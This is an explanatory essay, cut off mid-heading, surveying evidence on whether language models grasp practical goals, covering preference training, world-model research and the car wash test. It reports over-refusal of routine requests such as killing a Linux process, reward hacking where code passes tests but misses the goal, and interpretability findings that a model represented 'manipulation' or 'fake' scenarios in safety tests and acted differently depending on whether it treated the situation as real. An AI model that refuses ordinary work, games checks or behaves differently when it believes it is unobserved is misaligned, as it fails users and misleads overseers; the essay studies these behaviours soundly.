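# Whether Language Models Understand Practical Goals and Consequences: The Evidence from Theory, Experiments and Agent Tasks

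## The difference between a plausible answer and a useful one

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its output is almost always fluent, but a fluent answer can still be useless to the person who asked. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out how often that happens and why.

In an early example from 2023, a user asks a chat model how to "kill" a Linux process. On Linux, an operating system common on servers, killing a process means stopping a running program. Lambert (2025) reproduces the model's four-paragraph reply in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model politely declines to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being", recommends the documentation, and suggests a few tools for finding out more about the process. One of those tools is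 `kill`, the command the user needed, but the model describes it as a way to gather information. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' guidelines for the training data and the instructions that a product adds to each conversation also shaped such replies. Such refusals have since become less common.

The reply is plausible output, meaning text or work that looks like a good answer whether or not it serves the purpose. The practical objective is the outcome that the person who set the task wants, which in this case is for the frozen program to stop running.

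### Agents and scaffolds

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, in which it reads the situation, uses a tool, sees the result and chooses the next action. Suppose an agent has to stop a frozen program. The software around the model sends it the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a command to list the running programs. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then picks out the frozen program and writes a command to stop it. A competent model also lists the programs again to check that the command worked. The loop ends when the model writes that the job is finished or reaches a step limit.

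Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process itself, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. It says an agent must get "ground truth" from its surroundings at every step, such as the result of a command, to assess its progress. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, describes coding agents as brute force tools for finding solutions, provided that somebody first reduces the problem to a clear goal, which is a large part of what a competent human worker does without being told.

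The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory, checklists and instructions, and it can hide a model's weaknesses or create new ones. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to fix bugs in software projects, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which start from the current folder, after the agent left the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, which mean the same thing from any folder, and the model then used it flawlessly. The change didn't make the model better at keeping track of its current folder. An agent's score therefore always depends on both the model and the scaffold.

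### What the training rewards

Training begins with text prediction. Developers cut an enormous collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's parameters θ to raise the sum

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

which adds up the log-probability that the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it. The reward at this stage is for likely text. Broad knowledge of the world comes along with it, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, but no assurance that the model will do what a user intends. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", Lambert writes, a model fresh from this stage might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. As a prediction that is quite reasonable, since lists of quiz questions exist. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, which is how it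 comes to answer "Paris". The formula stays the same, though they now apply it only to the response. The model still learns to match text that somebody has supplied.

The next stage rewards approved text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did it. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and compared rival answers from the model to the same prompt, marking which they preferred. From the comparisons the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the scores have to fit the rule

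P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

so that only the difference between two scores matters. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more probable the more reward they bring, to push the language model towards high-scoring answers.

Contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT, the model trained on human preferences, to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This shows only that training for approval increased approval. But InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, which is evidence that preference training changes more than style. The training still aims at the approval of particular people, "mostly our labelers and researchers" in the paper's words, who compare two texts and need not act on either.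 People can approve of an answer that will not help them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies one well-known case, a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has revealed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that optimising Claude 2 (2023) more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of this behaviour.

A score that generally favours good answers can still end up selecting bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small case in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before this training, it gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, on which the worst answer scores highly.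 The worst answer loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the best on acceptability, so a lead of more than 0.75 on the irrelevant feature gives it the highest reward. Someone inspecting ordinary outputs would probably miss the problem, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means harder optimisation. As λ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the worst answer. Over a real training run, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and eventually declines.

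Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check success without human judgement. They sample many attempts at each problem and make the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the reward as r = V(o, a), where the verifier V compares the model's output o with a known answer a. For code, V typically runs software tests.

Lambert gives the example of a Python function fib(n) that has to return the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Three tests check n = 0, 1 and 10. The sample answer computes fib(n) by calling fib(n − 1) and fib(n − 2), passes all three tests and earns the full reward of 1. But it is useless for finding the hundredth Fibonacci number, which no test checks, because it works out the same values over and over and would have to call itself more than 10²¹ times.

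Whether an answer passes a check can be a better guide to what people want than whether they approve of it, particularly when an agent learns from whether its actions solved the problem. Lambert regards models as robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, but he describes reinforcement learning in general as prone to produce outputs that satisfy the checker and miss the goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the check. Anthropic says that automated tests help verify that code works, but that human review remains crucial for seeing whether the code suits the larger system.

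Laboratories no longer run these stages in one standard sequence. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes recipes in which developers train many specialised versions of a model and merge them into one; Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. The kinds of reward have changed less. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes preference training, where a learned model of taste scores the output, from training on checks, where a program does. Neither score comes from the person with the frozen computer. Likely text, approved text and passed checks can all correlate with the practical objective, often strongly, but none of them is the same as that objective.

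### Three abilities, and what "understand" means

Understanding a practical goal involves several abilities. In another 2023 exchange that Lambert records, a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on an Ubuntu server, and the model apologised and declined. An administrator who received this request from a colleague would guess at a reason, perhaps that a script had run out of control and slowed the server. Inferring what a task is for is one of these abilities, and it often involves an unstated condition, a fact nobody mentions that must hold for an action to achieve the objective. The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has become a standard test of this ability.

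A useful answer also requires keeping track of the situation. If the script has restarted since the agent last checked, it has a new process number. A command that uses the old number will stop nothing or, if the system has since given that number to another program, stop the wrong one. The agent also has to foresee what an action will cause. Ubuntu runs some of its own background services in Python, and the company's website may well run in Python too. Stopping every Python process could shut these down, so an administrator who thinks of this will stop only the bad script.

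A model can correctly guess what a user wants and still stop the wrong program, so it helps to test the abilities involved separately. An experimenter can ask the model what the user wants without requiring any action, or change the situation halfway through and ask what is now true, or describe a command and ask what it will do.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, draw on a similar list from psychology: people who act towards a goal evaluate consequences, keep their behaviour consistent with the goal, attend to relevant information and ignore distractions. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

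GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average performance, R₀ the performance of random choices, and R* the performance it would reach if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. A model with weak abilities can therefore score a perfect 1 if it uses them fully. In one experiment, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, and could measure each block's height as often as it liked with an imprecise instrument. Most models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was a step towards building the tower, often because they took too few measurements. Today's systems have long overtaken the models tested, which were available in spring 2025, so the experiment's design is of more lasting interest than the scores. But the instructions state the goal in plain words, so the experiment cannot test whether a model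 would have inferred it.

Everitt and colleagues could run this test without a theory of what goes on inside a model. In the behavioural sense, a system understands a goal if its decisions change when relevant facts change and stay the same when irrelevant facts change. For example, advice about a frozen program should change if the user mentions that the program holds an unsaved document, but the substance of the advice should stay the same if only the program's name changes.

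A model might get familiar cases right by rote and then fail when the task changes. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow routes through city streets using compass directions, then tested them with left and right instead. With text-only inputs, the models started at 80.8% of steps correct on the changed task. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while fine-tuning on sample answers lowered it from the same starting point to 1.3%. A high score on one version of a task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, so a serious behavioural test has to vary the facts.

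Some claims go beyond behaviour to a model's inner states. One is that the model contains a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of an action. Another is that it comprehends things as a person does. Most of the available evidence is about behaviour. Someone deciding whether to give an agent the server's password mainly needs to know how it will behave, and its inner structure matters to that decision mostly as a clue to how it will behave in untested cases.

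### Two opposite ways to fail

An agent can lose track of its objective. The model that refused to discuss killing a process reacted to a single word and overlooked the user's purpose. On a long job this can happen gradually, as the agent keeps completing steps that no longer serve the goal. The hasty tower builders are a mild case, since they had an ability the goal required but did not fully use it.

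An agent can also follow the letter of an objective but go against its evident purpose. It would do this if it killed every Python process on the server, including the website, and reported success. Everitt and colleagues treat such behaviour as a danger of excessive goal-directedness, and observe that many ethical principles rely on the idea that a goal doesn't justify every means. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud. Whether the agent is pursuing its goal too hard or pursuing the wrong goal depends on what the goal includes. If the goal is the state of the world that the person actually wants, it probably never included profit from fraud.

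Fixing one of these failures tends to make another worse. An agent that persists through every obstacle will lose the objective less often, but it will also push through obstacles that somebody put there for a reason. An agent that refuses whenever a word is ambiguous will do little damage but, like the chat models of 2023, will also be of little use.

Each kind of evidence captures only part of the difference between a plausible answer and a useful one. A controlled question can isolate one ability, but it doesn't require the model to act. An automatic check covers only what its designers thought to test. Human graders judge finished work before it has had consequences. When an agent runs a shop for months, its decisions have real consequences, but the results don't show which ability failed.

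## Theoretical arguments and tests of what models represent

Well before researchers had agents to test, they argued over whether a system that learns from text could understand what people want or what follows from an action. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known negative answer in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, its visible marks or audible sounds, cannot learn what the language means.

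Bender and Koller use the term "communicative intent" for what a speaker wants to achieve with language, such as getting a window opened by saying "Open the window!" They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view a model trained only on text has no signal from which to learn the pairing.

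### Why text might not be enough

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and can't see either island. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

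The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, since all the meaning in the reply comes from A's interpretation. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. The octopus can't give A the advice needed to fend off a real bear.

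The octopus's reply about the catapult is merely plausible, and nobody notices the problem until something practical depends on the answer. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chat model will give sensible advice about bears, which counts against a simple reading of their argument but perhaps not against the argument itself. The octopus had read only messages between two people, while a large model has read survival guides, accident reports and arguments between people who have met bears. The question is how much of the world's structure text reflects. If Bender and Koller are right, a model should do well where people have written about similar situations and go wrong where success depends on something the text doesn't reflect.

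The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, which is what Bender and Koller mean by "language model." Today's models are rewarded for passing software tests, which gives them information from outside the text. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a test that runs the program supplies part of that meaning. The strict argument therefore covers only the first stage of training. How far it applies to later stages depends on how much information about the world the rewards provide, which is a good deal for code and much less for running a shop.

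Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) made a less absolute case in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They separate formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. The human brain relies on different mechanisms for the two. *Large Language Models* (2023) recounts their example of people with aphasia, a language disorder, who may have trouble forming sentences but can compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what other people think. Mahowald and colleagues claim that models show roughly the reverse pattern, forming excellent sentences but thinking unreliably.

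If that is right, the quality of a model's prose is weak evidence of whether its advice will work. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of early 2023 surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional tasks, where they often needed specialised fine-tuning or outside modules. Developers have since added a great deal of both, so the improvement of later models fits this view well. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two competences also occupy separate mechanisms inside a network, and suggests that if they don't, separating them may take new architectures or training procedures.

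An older difficulty is how to handle facts that nobody states. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to artificial intelligence, tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic. To prove that a person could look up a telephone number and then make the call, they had to add a premise that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after opening the directory. They might have needed one such premise for every combination of fact and action, or 100,000 for a thousand facts and a hundred actions. The frame problem, in its original form, is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

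Philosophers later widened the frame problem into a question about relevance. In Daniel Dennett's 1984 version, a robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't work out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build a robot that checks the side effects of every action, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that most things stay as they are, but how a reasoner picks out the few unstated facts that matter is a harder problem.

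Training on text gives language models a statistical sense of what usually matters in a situation, and they don't reason from lists of premises, so they mostly avoid the second robot's failure. They can still make the first robot's mistake when a decisive fact is so obvious that people rarely write it down, or when the wording of a request draws attention elsewhere, as in the car wash question. If this is right, errors should cluster on unstated conditions, and a reminder of the missing fact should fix many of them.

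### Why prediction or success might require a model of the world

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, answers the argument from form. People wrote the training documents to achieve something. Their goals are not given to the model, but inferring them well makes the next word easier to predict. For example, the best continuation of a half-finished letter about a broken boiler depends on whether the writer wants a repair or a refund, and the first paragraph usually contains hints. Training a model to predict text therefore also pushes it to infer the purposes behind the text. Andreas surveys evidence that even the error-prone models of 2022 inferred and used representations of writers' intentions, beliefs and goals.

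Andreas claims this only in what he calls a "specific, narrow sense". The goals are those of the text's likely author, who may not be the user. This explains why the model adds more quiz questions after the one about the capital of France, since the likely author is someone compiling a quiz. If Andreas is right, a model should infer purposes best where people's writing shows them, and it should produce careless work when a prompt looks like the work of a careless author. But a model could infer what an author wants without knowing whether the author's plan would succeed, because people write down many bad plans.

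Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. This world model approximates the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The proof needs several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. There are at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as fetching a tool and then fixing a machine, or a choice between sequences, such as fixing the machine or alerting an engineer. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.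 For every goal ψ of depth up to n, the agent has to satisfy

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves ψ).

The number δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. At δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and at δ = 1 the condition demands nothing. An outsider who knows how the agent acts under different goals can then work out estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

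|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The better an agent is and the longer the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the world model its behaviour must contain.

The method is to offer the agent a choice. Suppose that a restart command works with some probability P. The outsider sets a goal with two alternatives: run the command 100 times and see at most 60 successes, or run it 100 times and see more than 60. The agent has to commit itself with its first action. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative, so its pick reveals whether its behaviour fits a P above or below roughly 0.6, and further choices with other cut-offs narrow the range. (The agent must be able to return to the starting state to try again, which is why the proof assumes that every state is reachable.)

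For example, if n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every goal of up to 101 subgoals. When P = 0.5, the error is then at most √(0.5 / (100 × 0.5)) = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent instead achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate on goals of up to 11 subgoals, the bound becomes √(0.5 / (10 × 0.1)), or about 0.71. This doesn't constrain the estimate, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5.

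Even the more competent agent can miss rare outcomes. If a command takes down a company's website once in a hundred runs, P is 0.01 and the bound for that agent is about 0.02. The proof therefore doesn't exclude an agent that treats the outage as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that any imperfect agent can have unlikely transitions it never has to learn, and these may include the accidents its owner most wants it to foresee.

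They also prove that agents need no world model if their goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Even when such an agent is optimal, its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. So on this theory, competence at long and varied tasks is strong evidence that an agent understands consequences, unlike competence at one-step tasks, which is weak evidence.

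This doesn't settle the matter for agents that often fail, because the condition has to hold for the agent's worst goal. If the agent always fails at even one of the goals the proof relies on, δ equals 1 and the proof gives no bound. Richens and colleagues tried their method on such agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, provided that the agent did well on average at long goals. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than an office. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the settings in its title and to less general agents, and its proof needs only goals made up of two subgoals.

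Richens and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can encode a world model even if the agent doesn't use it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent reliably achieves long and varied goals, which is the point in dispute for agents built on language models. If they did this in the real world, few people would still ask whether they understand consequences.

### Board games, streets and planets

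Another approach is to train a network in a small domain whose rules the researchers know completely, then look for those rules in the network. The classic case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and used it to recover the state of the board. When they edited the activity to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This was early evidence that training a network to predict sequences could produce an internal model that the network uses.

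*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified game of Connect Four to show that legal moves alone are a poor test of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. A model should accept the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and it should be able to distinguish sequences that lead to different positions.

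The researchers also re-tested the two original Othello networks, which had looked equally good on the older tests. The one trained on random synthetic games did well on the new tests and kept playing almost perfectly when they forced it to make odd moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on the new tests and broke down immediately under forced moves.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a series of turns given by compass direction, then trained transformers to predict the next turn. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. On unfamiliar trips, all of them produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers reconstructed the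 street map implied by the random-walk model's turns, it included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

They then introduced detours, replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model did well at the task it had been trained on but often failed after a few detours, which a taxi driver who knows the city could handle easily.

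Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about one of them. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits to get a characteristic pattern. In the random-walk model, these patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The researchers could also use the patterns to change the taxi's moves. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they edited the model's internal representation of its position to a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then made the correct move for the new position, which it never did without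 the edit.

So this network had an accurate map and used it, but its main problem was keeping track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. On unusual rides, particularly long ones still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal throughout their version of the detour test, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but more than a quarter of rides still failed.

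The shortest-route model did not do so well. The table compares the two.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal on ordinary routes | about 100% | about 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are replaced | 0% | 51% | Vafa and colleagues |
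| Intersections identifiable from internal activity with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |

Both networks look perfect on ordinary routes, and the difference between them comes mainly from their training data. The network trained only on efficient routes learned to produce efficient routes, while the one trained on aimless wandering had to learn where the streets went. The Othello networks show the same pattern, since those trained on random games represented the board better than those trained on expert games. A language model's training text may resemble expert play more than wandering, insofar as people publish finished work more often than their mistakes, but the taxi data can't settle that. Agents that learn by trial and error do at least see what happens after a mistake.

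Beckmann and colleagues also weaken the common inference that a system lacks knowledge if it fails a behavioural test. The system may have the knowledge but lose track of its situation, as when an agent knows what a command does but has forgotten which folder it is in. In that case, better tracking might help more than further training on facts.

A network can also predict well without learning the causes of what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a series of planetary positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems it hadn't seen, where 1 would be exact. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, but Isaac Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers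 wanted to know whether the network had also gone from predicting orbits to learning this force.

The researchers trained the network further to output the force on each planet, giving it a small share of the true values as examples. If it had learned Newton's law, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five random samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison system that directly received the masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time. The network seems to have learned local rules that worked for predicting orbits but didn't carry over to predicting forces.

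In Othello, the same study found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. The networks had learned little more about the board than their training task required. Beckmann and colleagues found this kind of grouping in the taxi network too, where it helped, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn. A network can use such a shortcut and still have a real map. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure on orbits as still unclear and looks for it in the assumptions built into the network.

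These networks are all small and specialized, so it is uncertain how far the lesson applies to large language models. Vafa and colleagues also gave some general models from 2024 and earlier a logic puzzle about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after two sets of clues that left the same possibilities open. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores shouldn't be applied to current ones. The method still applies, because a model with a patchy grasp of a situation should answer standard questions well but give inconsistent answers when the same facts are presented differently.

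### Whether internal representations drive the output

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To learn whether a plan or an expected outcome guides a model's words, researchers therefore have to change the representation and see whether the words change. Anthropic had some early success with this method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as *J-Space* (2026) notes in a sceptical review of attempts to interpret models' internal representations. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model represented a candidate for the final word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line with a different ending, so it had planned ahead by a few words.

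Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more general method, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h. For every layer ℓ the researchers computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

the average effect of a small change in h at that layer and position t on the network's final state at the same or any later position t′, taken over 1,000 prompts. From this they could estimate which words any internal state disposes the model to use, now or later. They call the part of the network's activity that is describable in this way the J-space.

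To test whether the J-space affects the model's answers, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they swapped it for "Rugby" and left the rest of the model's activity unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across many trials with different categories, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the network's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

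Other experiments come closer to reasoning about a task than naming a sport does. When the model had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, but neither appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This looks a little like the distinction between formal and functional competence, although the researchers divided the abilities differently.

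In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space when the output gave no hint of them. In some tests "fake" and "fictional" appeared, as if the model had registered that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes emerged, which showed that the model's behaviour had depended in part on whether it represented the situation as real.

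If representations like these guide decisions in general, changing how a model represents an outcome should change what it chooses to do. The evidence is strongest for single words and short reasoning, and much weaker for an agent's choices over a long task. The method can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. It also doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. A model may clearly represent an action as "safe", act on that representation, and delete the wrong database.

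Information can also guide the output without entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared there while the model was still reading the passage. The information a model has ready to report therefore depends partly on the question, which is a reason to be careful with experiments that compare what models say they know with what they do.

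## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, a condition the question leaves unstated.

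In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) ran a larger test for Opper, a company that offers many developers' models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice, with no other instructions. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive", the correct answer. When Wunderlich asked every model ten times, only 5 were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 were wrong every time, and the remaining 15 gave mixed answers. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten.

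The typical wrong answer was to walk because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense for an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In ten later runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Perfect scores also did not correspond to general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, got ten out of ten, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got four.

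The survey firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive", a higher share than for all but seven of the models. Nearly three in ten people chose walking, which lends some support to the objection that the question is ambiguous. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes how defenders of the models blamed the testers for leaving out information, since the car might, for instance, already be at the car wash. *The Car Wash Test* replies that listeners assume ordinary defaults, such as that the user is with the car and the car runs, unless somebody mentions special circumstances. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, adds that a model that asked about every such point would soon annoy people.

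The models' own explanations also count against the objection. An answer that relied on the car already being at the car wash would probably mention it, but the usual wrong answer discusses only distance and fuel. The human figure is hard to interpret because, according to Wunderlich, participants had two buttons and no time to think. If 43% of them read the question properly and chose "drive", and the others pressed a button at random, the total for "drive" would be the same 71.5%.

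The original question is no longer much use as a test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says models have by now learned it from the internet. A new model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car must be there, or the question may have appeared in its training data.

### How distance affects the answer

Even without such leaks, a right answer is ambiguous evidence. A model might answer "drive" because it takes the car into account, or because it favours driving whenever the choice is between walking and driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that these two kinds of model give different answers only when the condition no longer applies. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, and a model that still answers "drive" was probably not taking the car into account.

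Li and colleagues began with seven open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. For each question they calculated the score

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive if the model favours walking and negative if it favours driving. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. If the condition decided the matter, the model would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and its score would stay below zero throughout.

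No model behaved like that. In all seven, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop but was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 units depending on the model. The need for the car therefore shifted each model towards driving but did not override the effect of distance. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B had a score of +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash, and even the lower score makes walking about 130 times as probable as driving. The model still favoured walking to the car wash at 1 kilometre and first favoured driving there at 2 kilometres, compared with 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

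One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question. However, its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, so it had little preference for walking to begin with, and a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. It did well here but chose "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. In the broader test that Li and colleagues ran next, it correctly answered only 31.7% of the questions most like the car wash one.

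The experiment covers only three errands and seven models. It also measures the preferred answer before the model writes any reasoning, so a model that normally reasons at length might do better in ordinary use. A constant shift can also be enough in practice. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose correctly at every price. But a strong enough cue can outweigh the condition, which makes a model hard to trust in untested cases.

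### From five hundred questions to a hundred pairs

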